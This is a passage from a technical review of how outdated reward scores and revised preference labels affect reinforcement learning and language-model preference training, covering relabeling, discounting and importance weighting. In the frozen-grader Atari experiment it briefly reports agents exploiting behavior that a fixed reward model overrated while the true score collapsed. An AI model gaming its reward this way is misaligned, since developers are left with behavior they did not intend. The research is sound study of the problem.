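The formulas describe the end point of training, and real training usually stops earlier. Zhang notes that a finite training step need not reach the KL-penalized optimum. The starting weights then matter, although they do not appear in the formula. For two responses, let $\ell$ be the policy's log-odds in favor of A and $p = \sigma(\ell)$ the corresponding probability. The gradient of the KL-penalized objective with respect to $\ell$ is

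$$p(1-p)\,\big[\Delta - \beta(\ell - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the policy is confident, so a strongly trained habit changes slowly at first. Suppose earlier training has raised A to 98%. The developer now resets the reference to an even split and trains with a gap of $-1$ and $\beta = 1$, but keeps the old weights. The optimum is 27%, as before. If this policy and a fresh one starting at 50% both follow this gradient in small steps of equal size, the old policy falls only from 98% to 94% in the time the fresh one takes to reach 30%. Resetting the reference without resetting the weights may therefore change the policy much less than the formula implies.

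The order of the data matters for the same reason. The result for pooled preferences assumes that the reward model is trained to convergence on a mix of old and new labels. A reward model trained fully on old pairs and then briefly on new ones stays closer to the old standard, but long training on new pairs alone can largely overwrite it.

A neural network also shares its parameters across situations, unlike the tables and separate scores in the derivations. For example, a reward model might have a single adjustable number, the bonus for a long answer. Old scores on half of the prompts imply a bonus of 1.0, and new scores on the other half imply a penalty of 0.2. A table would keep each prompt's own standard, but a least-squares fit gives a bonus of 0.4 everywhere, so the old scores affect prompts that the old version never judged. Real networks are far more flexible, and how far old judgments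 spread in them is an empirical question. The choice of loss also matters more when capacity is limited. Zhang shows that two methods with the same ideal optimum can produce different results if the network cannot represent that optimum.

In the tabular theory, identical data lead to identical values wherever the data cover the choices, but networks can depart far from this result. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents at the same time on the same stored experience from a simulated hopping robot, but only one agent controlled the robot. The other agent performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. The researchers attribute this to unrealistic estimates for actions that the data cover poorly, which the second agent could not correct by trying those actions. The experiment did not involve outdated scores, so in a real buffer such errors would add to the effects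 of the averaging.

Finally, old judgments can still affect a value network's training after every stored reward has been updated. Suppose a developer revises the grader and immediately relabels the entire replay buffer. The target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ now uses the new reward, but its $Q$ term is the network's own estimate, which it learned from the old rewards.

The Bellman update, which recomputes every estimate from the reward and the next estimates, is a contraction, as Fujimoto and colleagues recall. Each full sweep reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. After $n$ sweeps,

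$$\max_{s,a} |Q_n - Q^*_{\mathrm{new}}| \;\le\; \gamma^n \max_{s,a} |Q_0 - Q^*_{\mathrm{new}}|$$

where $Q^*_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the correct value under the new reward. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, halving the error can take 69 sweeps.

For example, suppose action A leads into an endless loop in which the old version's reward was 0.1 too high at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to an overestimate of $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. Action B has no such error, and its true value is 1 higher than A's. After relabeling, the overestimate shrinks by 1% per sweep, so the agent keeps choosing A for about 230 sweeps.

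Many systems slow this down further with a target network, a delayed copy of the value network that supplies the estimates for the next situation. After every update, the copy moves a small fraction $\tau$ of the way toward the main network. Even if the main network fits its targets perfectly each time, each update only multiplies the error by $1-\tau(1-\gamma)$. With $\tau = 0.005$, the agent in the example would need about 46,000 updates to switch to B. In actor-critic methods, where a separate policy network learns from the value network, the policy then needs more time to adjust. These numbers are calculated for a simple case, not measured, and they depend strongly on how far ahead the agent looks. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same initial overestimate of 10, the switch would take 22 sweeps. When a language model's whole answer counts as one action, there is no next situation, so this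 particular lag doesn't occur.

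## Experiments with replayed experience in games and simulated robots

Games and simulated robots allow the most direct test of outdated scores because researchers know the true reward, such as the game's score or the robot's walking speed. Researchers hide this reward from the agent, train the agent on a learned reward model, and measure how much true reward it earns. This shows whether old scores made the agent perform worse or only behave differently.

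In most of these experiments, a program called a scripted teacher replaces human labelers. It compares two short clips of behavior and picks the one with more true reward. The teacher's standard stays fixed while the reward model changes as it learns from more comparisons, so an outdated score is usually a less accurate estimate of the same standard.

### Keeping stored scores current

On-policy training avoids old scores but needs a lot of new experience, so researchers looked for ways to reuse old experience without its old scores.

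Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, avoided outdated scores by never storing scores. They trained a value-based agent on nine Atari games, starting from human demonstrations. Each entry in the replay buffer held an observation, an action, a discount factor and the next observation, and the current reward model scored each batch when the program drew it. The buffer held the latest million steps plus all the demonstrations, and they updated the reward model every 100,000 steps. If the program had stored scores, a single batch could have mixed scores from about ten versions of the objective, and the demonstrations could have kept scores from the start of training.

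Scoring on use costs about as much as relabeling. The agent drew 32 entries every four steps, or 800,000 in the time between two versions of the reward model. Relabeling would have meant scoring the full million once per version. (The agent also used value targets that span three steps, which need more than one reward per entry.)

The buffer did store one number that depends on the reward, the sampling priority. As in other prioritized buffers, the program updated an entry's priority only when it drew that entry. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such priorities change how often an agent replays an experience but not its content. An old priority therefore can't bring back an old score, but it can delay when an experience gets its new one. Ibarz and colleagues made the chance of a draw proportional to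 the square root of the priority, so an entry with a stored error of 0.01 was drawn a fifth as often as one with 0.25. They ran no comparison with stored rewards, so their experiments don't show how much harm the design prevented.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, chose to store the scores and replace all of them after every revision. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent explores without any feedback. Its reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current situation and the $k$-th most similar one in the buffer, so it learns to seek variety.
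2. At regular intervals, the teacher compares pairs of clips. The program adds the answers to a preference dataset that also keeps all earlier answers.
3. The reward model trains on this dataset.
4. The new reward model rescores every entry in the replay buffer.
5. The agent collects new experience, which the program scores and stores. The value network and the policy train on random batches from the buffer until the next round of feedback.

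The first time the program reaches step 4, it replaces the exploration rewards, which have nothing to do with the task. On later passes, it replaces the rewards that earlier reward models estimated.

Much of the later work builds on PEBBLE, and relabeling is still used. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a language model supplies the preferences for a traffic-control agent, and the program relabels all stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

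### What happens without relabeling

Lee and colleagues tested how much relabeling contributed on Quadruped-walk, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. The teacher answered 1,400 queries, and the researchers averaged ten runs. Relabeling improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. They published the result as a learning curve, which shows the direction of the effect but gives no exact figure for its size. The result also comes from only one task.

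The test is quite extreme. If a program revises the reward model every 20,000 steps, keeps all experience and never relabels it, 90% of the stored scores come from replaced versions after 200,000 steps. The agent then learns from an average of all the versions, as derived in the previous section, and the earliest versions were trained on very few comparisons. If a developer made only one small correction late in training, the outdated scores would be much closer to the current model's.

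An agent that relabels its old experience can still perform well when its reward model changes during training. On three locomotion tasks with 1,400 queries, PEBBLE performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An on-policy agent based on the method of Christiano and colleagues performed worse than its own algorithm did with the true reward. The two agents differed in more than their use of old experience, so this comparison supports PEBBLE as a whole, not relabeling alone.

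A narrower test leaves old labels on only one known part of the buffer. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) had simulated robots act at random for 50,000 steps and gave every step a reward of zero, the lowest possible. They trained the reward model on these labels before any feedback arrived and put the same experience into the agent's buffer. Their usual method relabeled this experience each time the reward model changed. The ablation left the rewards at zero throughout training and changed nothing else.

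Performance suffered on Walker-walk, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, with a teacher that gave numerical ratings. This result is also shown as a learning curve. Training lasted 500,000 steps. If the buffer kept everything, the frozen labels would have made up half of it after the first 50,000 steps of new experience, but only about a tenth by the end. Old labels can therefore visibly reduce performance even when they end up as a fairly small share of the buffer, at least if they make up most of it early on.

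The harm from these labels is a little surprising because they were nearly right. Muslimani and Taylor measured the true rewards of random behavior and found them close to zero. They suggest that the remaining error persists if nobody relabels the data, whereas relabeling may reduce it over time. The identical zeros may have done harm by hiding small differences between better and worse random movements, which an agent could learn from at the start of training. Alternatively, the reward model's scores may have shifted during training, so that zero no longer meant the same thing. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

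### How much scores change between versions

The damage from keeping an old score depends on how far it is from the current one. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) measured how much scores change between versions of the reward model. For each experience in the buffer, they calculated the variance of the rewards that successive versions predicted. They did this on two tasks, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, with ten runs for each setting.

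The researchers compared ordinary PEBBLE with their own method, REED, which also trains the reward model to predict what happens after each action. This extra task needs no labels, so the reward model can learn from all the agent's experience. When feedback was scarce, predicted rewards changed less from one version of the reward model to the next under REED. With 500 or more comparisons as feedback, the two methods differed little.

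Variance is a sensible measure here because it also counts uniform shifts, which put stored scores out of date without changing any preference.

REED agents also performed better. With 50 comparisons on Walker-walk, PEBBLE earned 21% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training, while the two versions of REED earned 66% and 62%. With 500 comparisons, PEBBLE earned 74% and the REED versions 86% and 90%. Outdated scores in the buffer can't explain the difference, since both methods relabel. A steadier reward may have made the value network easier to train, but the REED reward models were also better. Metcalf and colleagues found that new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward models did better with REED too. They conclude that stability explains only part of the improvement.

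### Relabeling also copies the grader's errors

Relabeling makes scores consistent with the current reward model, which may still be wrong. Muslimani and Taylor showed this by assigning zero reward to experience from a fully trained agent instead of a random one. Their method then failed on Cheetah-run, a running task, even though it relabels the buffer. The reward model had learned to assign zero reward to good behavior, and each relabeling could pass this error on to the agent.

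Metcalf and colleagues ran a similar test with preferences. One of their scripted teachers answered a random 10% of the queries incorrectly. The table shows PEBBLE's return on Quadruped-walk as a fraction of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, again averaged over training and ten runs.

| Comparisons | Teacher always right | Teacher wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
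| 100 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

More comparisons helped a great deal when the teacher was reliable, but with an unreliable teacher, 2,000 were hardly better than 200. But on Cheetah-run, the errors made almost no difference with 500 comparisons (0.86 and 0.84), so the effect depends strongly on the task.

This is worse than the theory of pooled preferences might suggest. In theory, a 10% minority of contrary labels cannot reverse the fitted preference for a single pair of responses, assuming that pair has many labels. In these experiments the teacher probably saw almost every pair only once, so a wrong label had no correct labels for the same pair to offset it. Outdated judgments differ from random mistakes in that they tend to be wrong in a consistent direction, but these experiments are still a reason to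 check the preference dataset as well as the buffer. PEBBLE relabels the buffer but never revises the teacher's old answers, which is harmless only because the teacher's standard is fixed.

### Freezing the grader

A reward model can also become outdated as the agent changes, even when every score in the buffer matches the model's current output. Ibarz and colleagues took the finished reward model from their most successful run on each of the nine Atari games, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent therefore had a fully trained reward model from the first step.

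The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply while the true game score collapsed, because the agents had found behavior that the reward model overrated. Since the reward model was frozen, this error was never corrected. During ordinary training, such behavior soon appears in the clips that the annotator compares, and the next version of the reward model can correct for it.

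This experiment tests the effect of an outdated grader, not of mixing old and new labels. The grader was outdated because it had learned to judge the first agent's behavior, and the second agent behaved differently. Every score already came from the latest available version of the grader, so relabeling the buffer would not have helped.

Metcalf and colleagues ran the same kind of test on simulated robots and found that frozen reward models do not always fail. On Walker-walk, new agents trained with a frozen reward model usually did slightly worse than the agents that had trained alongside it. On Quadruped-walk with more than 200 comparisons, new agents trained with a frozen REED reward model did better than the agents that had trained alongside it.

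An agent that trains alongside the reward model learns from every version in turn, and some of that learning may remain in its networks after relabeling. A new agent learns only from the last version, so its better result on Quadruped-walk could be due to carry-over in the original agent's networks. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the new agent also had an accurate reward for its entire training, and it did not outperform the original agent on Walker-walk or the Atari games.

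### Where the labels and the training effort go

More recent work mostly assumes relabeling and studies which experience the agent and the teacher should concentrate on. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) noticed that PEBBLE and similar methods often query the teacher about behavior the agent has abandoned. The answers may improve the reward model overall but do little for the behavior the agent is learning now. They instead chose clips from recent experience, usually the last ten trajectories. They also introduced hybrid replay, which draws half of each training batch from this recent experience and half from the whole buffer.

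They justify the two changes with a bound on the error of the value estimates. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the current policy's behavior, and $\alpha$ the value network's average error in estimating future learned reward. Both averages are over the situations and actions that the current policy $\pi$ encounters. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|Q^{\pi}_{\mathrm{true}} - \hat{Q}\big| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

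where $\hat{Q}$ is the value network's estimate and $Q^{\pi}_{\mathrm{true}}$ the correct value under the true reward. The proof follows the policy forward one step at a time. Each step adds at most $\epsilon$, discounted by another factor of $\gamma$, and the sum of these contributions is $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. (This treats the mix of situations as the same from one step to the next, which is an approximation.) With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can grow into a value error of 1. Asking about recent behavior is meant to reduce $\epsilon$, and hybrid replay to reduce $\alpha$.

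Hybrid replay helps separate the effect of old samples from the effect of old scores. The program still relabels the whole buffer, so both halves of the batch have current scores and differ only in how recently the agent collected the samples. On its own, hybrid replay performed slightly better in some tasks, but the large improvements came from combining it with recent queries. Once the scores are current, there seems to be little to gain from replaying less old experience. The tests used one fixed teacher per task, so they don't show whether the same holds when old experience also has old labels.

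*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that reward models score behavior reliably when it resembles the clips in the preference dataset, but less reliably when the policy tries something new. Errors close to the current policy are especially harmful because they directly affect its next update. The paper's method sends the agent to explore nearby behavior that the dataset covers poorly, then asks the teacher about a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar clips. On continuous control tasks, it used feedback and experience more efficiently than earlier methods. As in the frozen-grader test, the problem comes from behavior that is new to the reward model rather than from scores left over from an earlier version.

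In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) concentrate on recent behavior by asking about clips that the current policy would be likely to produce. They warn that this alone gives overly local guidance and leads to overestimated values, because the model overfits to early feedback. Their method, PoLiCER, therefore also resets the reward estimator and its associated value function at times chosen from the value network's outputs.

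Of the methods in this section, PoLiCER most directly addresses the effects of earlier training that remain in the networks. Relabeling changes the rewards in the buffer but not the value network, which must then unlearn the old reward. Muslimani and Taylor's settings for locomotion tasks suggest that this can take a long time. Their reward model changed every 20,000 steps, the networks trained once per step, the discount factor was 0.99, and the target network moved 0.5% of the way toward the main network at every second update. With these settings, 61% of the overestimate in the earlier example of an overrated endless loop would remain when the reward model next changed. Real errors are often shorter-lived, and PEBBLE evidently works despite them. A reset removes such errors at once, and the agent can then relearn its values from the relabeled buffer without collecting the experience again.

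The full PoLiCER method outperformed existing methods on a range of locomotion and manipulation tasks. Because it combines new queries with resets, this result doesn't isolate the effect of carry-over. Overfitting to early feedback can also occur without outdated labels, since an early label can still be correct and have too much influence.

### From control tasks to language models

These experiments favor relabeling partly because of their setup. The scripted teacher keeps one standard, and each new reward model is trained on more of the teacher's answers than the last, so replacing an old score with a new one is nearly always an improvement. When a language model's developer revises a rubric, the new version may express a different standard and may contain new mistakes. No experiment described here changed the teacher's standard partway through training, so none measures how long an agent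 keeps pursuing a goal that its developer has dropped.

Relabeling also takes unusually little compute in these tasks. Muslimani and Taylor's reward model had four hidden layers of 128 units each, and it scored a short list of numbers describing the robot's position and movement. A language-model grader may have billions of parameters and must read a whole answer, which can be very long. Rescoring everything after each revision then takes substantial compute, so a developer has more reason to ask which old scores are worth replacing.

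Some effects of old scores are probably stronger in control tasks than in language-model training. For example, the value network's lag after relabeling doesn't occur when a language model's whole answer counts as one action. Language-model training also usually replays far less old experience.

Other effects may be weaker or missing in control tasks. The robots in these experiments start with untrained networks and practice a single task, so they keep testing what they learned from old scores against new experience. A language model starts with habits from earlier training, often has a KL penalty that keeps it close to those habits, and answers prompts on thousands of subjects. Old judgments on a rare subject could go uncorrected because few new answers concern it.

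## Experiments with old preference data in language models

Some language model experiments, unlike those on control tasks, change the judge's standard partway through the data. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) changed the judge but kept the same kinds of responses. They found that a model trained on old and new preference pairs together can end up with the old judge's preferences. Wolf and colleagues' policies, however, did best when the reward model trained on every pair from every earlier round. The two results are compatible because Wolf and colleagues changed the responses and kept the same judge.

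### When the judge changes

Son and colleagues took prompts and pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and randomly assigned each of 10,000 training pairs to one of 100 time steps. PairRM, a model that compares two responses side by side, labeled the pairs from before step 51, 66 or 81, depending on the experiment, and so supplied 50%, 65% or 80% of the training labels. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, labeled the remaining training pairs and 500 test pairs that represented the present. Because the time steps were random, the old and new pairs differed only in which model had labeled them. The researchers also varied the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100%.

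The researchers trained Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on this data with ordinary DPO. They then tested whether the policy's implicit scores ($h$ in the DPO loss) ranked the test pairs as ArmoRM did. When the judges disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, the model learned mainly PairRM's preferences. A variant of DPO that gives old pairs less weight was up to 20 percentage points more accurate, and it stayed above the 50% accuracy expected from guessing in every setting.

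The share of training labels that match the new judge explains most of this. If the old judge supplied a share $w$ of the labels and the judges disagree on a share $\rho$ of the pairs, then a share $1 - w\rho$ of the labels matches those the new judge would give. With the latest switch ($w = 0.8$) and complete disagreement ($\rho = 1$), this is only 20%, so the model trains on four wrong labels for every right one. Each pair has only one label, so the old judge's labels form a majority across similar pairs, not within a single pair.

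On this dataset, the two methods performed about equally when the judges disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer. This is expected for the two earlier switches, after which 65% and 55% of the labels still match the new judge. After the switch at step 81, 44% match, so a gap would have been less surprising.

Most revisions of a grader probably change far fewer labels. If a revision reverses 10% of them, a dataset labeled entirely by the old version still agrees with the new one on 90% of pairs, so average accuracy would hardly show the problem. But the reversed labels may all concern one habit, such as writing long answers, and a model could learn that habit thoroughly while ranking nearly everything else correctly.

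The harm also appeared with other kinds of change. In one experiment, the labels switched from ArmoRM's helpfulness score to its safety score, using prompts from a public dataset on harmlessness. This resembles a developer deciding mid-project to put safety before helpfulness. Discounting old pairs helped more when the switch was more recent. When the scores changed gradually, discounting still improved accuracy by more than 10 points.

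Another experiment used survey questions about global issues, with preferences that drifted from those of US respondents to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Ordinary DPO reached about 55% accuracy, and the discounted version reached more than 60%. Adding the time step to each prompt made no meaningful difference. This is a little surprising, because in theory a model blends the versions when it can't see which one produced a label. One possible reason is that the test represented step 101, which never appeared in training.

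All these tests measured how the models ranked responses they were given, not what the models wrote. The results show that old labels can dominate what a model learns, but they don't show how visible the old standard would be in its answers.

### Giving old pairs less weight

The discounted method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a factor that shrinks with age:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_{w,i}) - h(y_{l,i})\,]\big)$$

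Here $t_i$ is the time step of the label, $T$ is the present, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. In the UltraFeedback experiments, $T$ was 101 and $\gamma$ was 0.95, so pairs from step 100 had full weight, and the weight halved for about every 13.5 steps of age. A pair from step 50 had 7.7% of the weight of a pair from step 100.

The table shows how this changes PairRM's share of the total weight. The last column gives the same calculation for a milder discount.

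| Switch at step | PairRM's share of labels | Share of weight, $\gamma = 0.95$ | Share of weight, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 7% | 38% |
| 66 | 65% | 16% | 53% |
| 81 | 80% | 35% | 71% |

With $\gamma = 0.95$, PairRM's labels end up with less than half of the total weight in every case, so NS-DPO can follow ArmoRM even if the judges always disagree. With $\gamma = 0.99$, PairRM's labels would still have more than half of the weight after the two later switches.

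Discounting also discards information. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the 10,000 weighted pairs reduce random error about as well as 3,850 equally weighted ones. But when ArmoRM labeled everything and there was no switch, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO, so the lost information made little difference in that test.

A simpler option is to drop all data older than some cutoff. Son and colleagues tried this on a synthetic problem with known preferences that stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. The best window, 33 steps, eventually matched the accuracy of NS-DPO but needed more training. Longer windows included contradictory labels, and the model learned more slowly with a window of 10 steps. NS-DPO was less sensitive to its setting, $\gamma$, and kept its accuracy above 80% for any value between 0.5 and 0.97.

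The theoretical result concerns regret, the difference in expected current reward between the best policy for the present objective and the policy that training produces. Let $n$ be the number of pairs, $d$ the number of parameters, and $B$ the total distance that the correct parameters move during data collection. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

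$$d\,\sqrt{B}\;n^{-1/4} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data. When preferences are fixed, standard methods have bounds of order $n^{-1/2}$, which halve with four times as much data. Since $B$ measures only the total distance, a sudden switch affects the bound as much as a slow drift over the same distance.

An old pair reduces random error but also pulls the estimate toward the earlier objective, so the formula for $\gamma$ discounts old data more strongly when the objective drifts more. The synthetic problem has 8 parameters and 100 steps of data, and the parameters move a total distance of about 3.14. For these values the formula gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.94, inside the range that worked. In practice a developer wouldn't know $B$. The proof also assumes at least some data from every time step and a simple class of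 policies, in which the logarithm of a response's probability is linear in the parameters up to normalization.

NS-DPO requires a timestamp for when the judge gave each label. The date of a dataset file isn't enough, because it only shows when someone assembled the file. Even a correct date is an imperfect substitute for the version of the objective. If two versions of a guideline were in use during the same month, a discount based on age can't separate their labels. A developer who records the version with each label can set the weights by version instead.

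Knowing the date of the switch also makes it easier to choose $\gamma$. In the helpfulness and safety experiments, the researchers used that date to set $\gamma$ so that pairs from just before the switch had a weight of about 1% or less. But a developer who knows the date could also relabel the old pairs, which would keep the many labels that are still correct. Discounting seems more useful when the standard drifts gradually, or when judging the old responses again would be too expensive.

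### Four rounds with an unchanged judge

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the judge labeled them. The researchers then trained a reward model on the labels, from the same starting point each time. This model was much smaller than the judge, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments. They compared three training sets: the latest pairs only, all pairs so far, and a sample from all rounds that was no larger than one round's data.

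Using all pairs gave the highest true scores from the second round on, but by the fourth round this training set was four times as large as the others. The constant-size sample did only slightly better than the latest pairs alone, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having more data. The old responses did no visible harm, even though they made up about three-quarters of that sample in the fourth round.

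Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that helps explain this. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model, $r^*$ the reward it is meant to predict, and $L$ its mean squared error on the distribution that supplied its training data. Its average error on the current policy's answers is then limited by

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r^*]\big| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{L}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi}{D_{\mathrm{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

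where $D_\pi$ and $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ are the probabilities of a prompt and answer under the current policy and in the training data. If a style of answer makes up 1% of the training data and 50% of the current policy's output, $C$ is about 5, so a typical error of 0.05 in training could grow to 0.25. But if a quarter of the training data comes from the current policy, $C$ can't exceed 2, whatever the other three-quarters contain. Old responses therefore do limited damage as long as the dataset also has enough recent ones, and they can reduce $L$ by adding more labels.

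The bound assumes a single correct reward $r^*$. If some labels follow a standard that has since been replaced, the reward model learns a blend of the two standards, and $L$ stays above zero no matter how many labels the developer collects. Old data can therefore help in one study and harm in the other.

The researchers also tried keeping old reward models instead of old pairs. They combined the scores of all reward models so far by taking the mean or the minimum, or averaged the models' weights into a single network. With reward models of 70 million parameters, none of these methods clearly improved on using the latest model alone. With 160 million, the mean and the minimum worked much better and came close to the results of pooling all the data by the fourth round.

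Like the averaging of value estimates discussed earlier, combining scores from different versions makes sense only while the standard stays the same. If the standard had changed before the fourth round, taking the mean would have given three-quarters of the weight to outdated versions. Taking the minimum would have let a low score from any old version rule out an answer that the current version rates highly.

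Reusing an old policy was the most harmful choice. A policy that continued from an over-optimized predecessor didn't recover (see the first section). The preference data can't be the cause, because policies that used the same sampling method but restarted from the original model each round improved every time. In theory, repeated training with a KL penalty also preserves the effect of earlier rewards, but the penalty in this experiment was only 0.0001. It probably did little to keep the policy close to its starting point, so the loss of variety in the policy's answers is the more likely cause.

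Starting from a blend of earlier policies didn't rescue runs that had strongly over-optimized an early reward model either. So in a single experiment with the same judge throughout, old preference pairs were useful, unlike an old policy's weights.

### Old responses with new labels

If a change of judge explains the conflict, old responses should still be useful once a single judge has labeled them. We can check this with three studies that compare stored responses with fresh ones from the model in training, using the same judge for both. The stored responses mostly come from other models, not from earlier versions of the same policy, but they are still relevant because the current policy didn't write them.

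In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used PairRM to relabel UltraFeedback's stored responses and to label the fresh ones. They then trained three models with DPO and measured how often a judge preferred the models' answers to reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, correcting for answer length.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO on stored responses | After DPO on fresh responses |
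|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Training on stored responses improved all three models, though Phi-2 only barely, and it worked better than training on fresh responses for two of the three. Which kind worked better could also change during training. After one round on stored responses, Zephyr reached 33.3% with a second round on fresh responses, compared with 23.8% with a second round on the stored set.

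The researchers' explanation is that a model needs varied examples early in alignment and high-quality examples later. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were better than the stored set but less varied. In the first round, Zephyr reached 13.5%, almost the same as with its own fresh responses. When the Llama-3 responses followed a round on the stored set, it reached 29.3%, closer to the result with fresh responses than with stored ones. Quality and variety therefore seem to matter more than whether the current policy wrote the responses.

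Sun and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing data. The judge compares fresh responses with stored ones for the same prompts, and the developer trains on whichever set wins more often. Before training, fresh responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, so the rule picked the better set for each model in the table. The rule failed for Zephyr after a round of training on fresh responses, when fresh responses won 58% of comparisons but training on stored ones helped more.

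Son and colleagues used PairRM's labels for UltraFeedback responses as the outdated labels, while Sun and colleagues used PairRM's labels for responses from the same source as the correct ones. Whether a label is outdated depends on the objective the developer now wants, so it cannot be determined from the label alone.

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, found that whether fresh or stored responses work better also depends on the kind of task. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to label both. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on fresh responses gave win rates 5.7 points higher than training on stored ones in math and 7.0 points higher in coding. Stored responses were better by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 points in personal recommendations.

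An equal mix of stored and fresh data worked best overall, with the total number of pairs held constant. For a version of Llama 3.1 that had previously been trained only on example answers, the win rate was 14.2% with stored data, 15.2% with fresh data and 20.6% with the mix. Keeping only the best-scoring 40% of the stored pairs improved the mix further. Asking the model for more varied answers, or sampling them more randomly, did not have the same benefit, because answer quality fell.

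Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, labeled all responses with ArmoRM and again found that the result depends on the model being trained. For a lightly trained version of Mistral-7B, responses from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, worked better than fresh responses from the model itself. Fresh responses worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which already had much more training of this kind. The researchers' explanation is that the stronger model's answers scored higher but were less like what the models being trained would write. In their method, the stronger model writes only the first few words of an answer and the model being trained continues from there, which worked better than using either source alone.

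These three studies support the explanation for the conflict, but only indirectly. With a single judge, responses the current policy didn't write are often useful, and when they are worse than fresh ones, the reasons involve quality, variety and fit with the model. None of the studies directly measured the harm from outdated judgments by training one model on old pairs with their original labels and another on the same pairs with new labels.

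### Correcting a reward model for older responses

Old responses can cause problems even when the judge hasn't changed, because of the coverage problem that Ackermann and colleagues identified. A reward model fitted to an earlier policy's answers is statistically inconsistent, meaning that more labels on those answers don't bring it to the best fit for the current policy.

For example, suppose answers get better up to 200 words and worse beyond that, but the reward model can only represent a straight line. If the initial policy writes 50 to 150 words, the best line slopes upward, and more labels in that range don't change that. Once training has pushed the policy to 300 words, the reward model still favors longer answers, even though a line fitted to answers of around 300 words would slope downward.

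Importance weighting is a way to refit the reward model without new answers or labels. Each old pair gets a weight equal to its probability under the current policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under the initial policy $\pi_1$:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

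In the example, the few old pairs with unusually long answers would dominate the fit and tilt the line downward. With these weights, the reward model converges to the best one for the current policy.

The judge's preference probability $P$ cancels only if the judge hasn't changed. After a revision, the weight would need an additional factor of $P_{\mathrm{new}}/P_{\mathrm{old}}$. Without it, importance weights correct for old samples but not for outdated judgments. For judges that always pick the response they score higher, this factor is 1 if the new judge agrees with the label and 0 if it doesn't. Computing it requires the new judge's verdict on every pair, so the developer might as well relabel the data.

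Refitting after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues train in stages. They update the policy on 100,000 generated answers, then refit the reward model with new weights, reset the value network, and make the current policy the new KL reference before the next stage. The table compares three stages with standard training by how often a larger reward model scored the policy's answers higher than reference answers. The larger model also labeled the original pairs.

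| Task and model | Standard training | Three corrected stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
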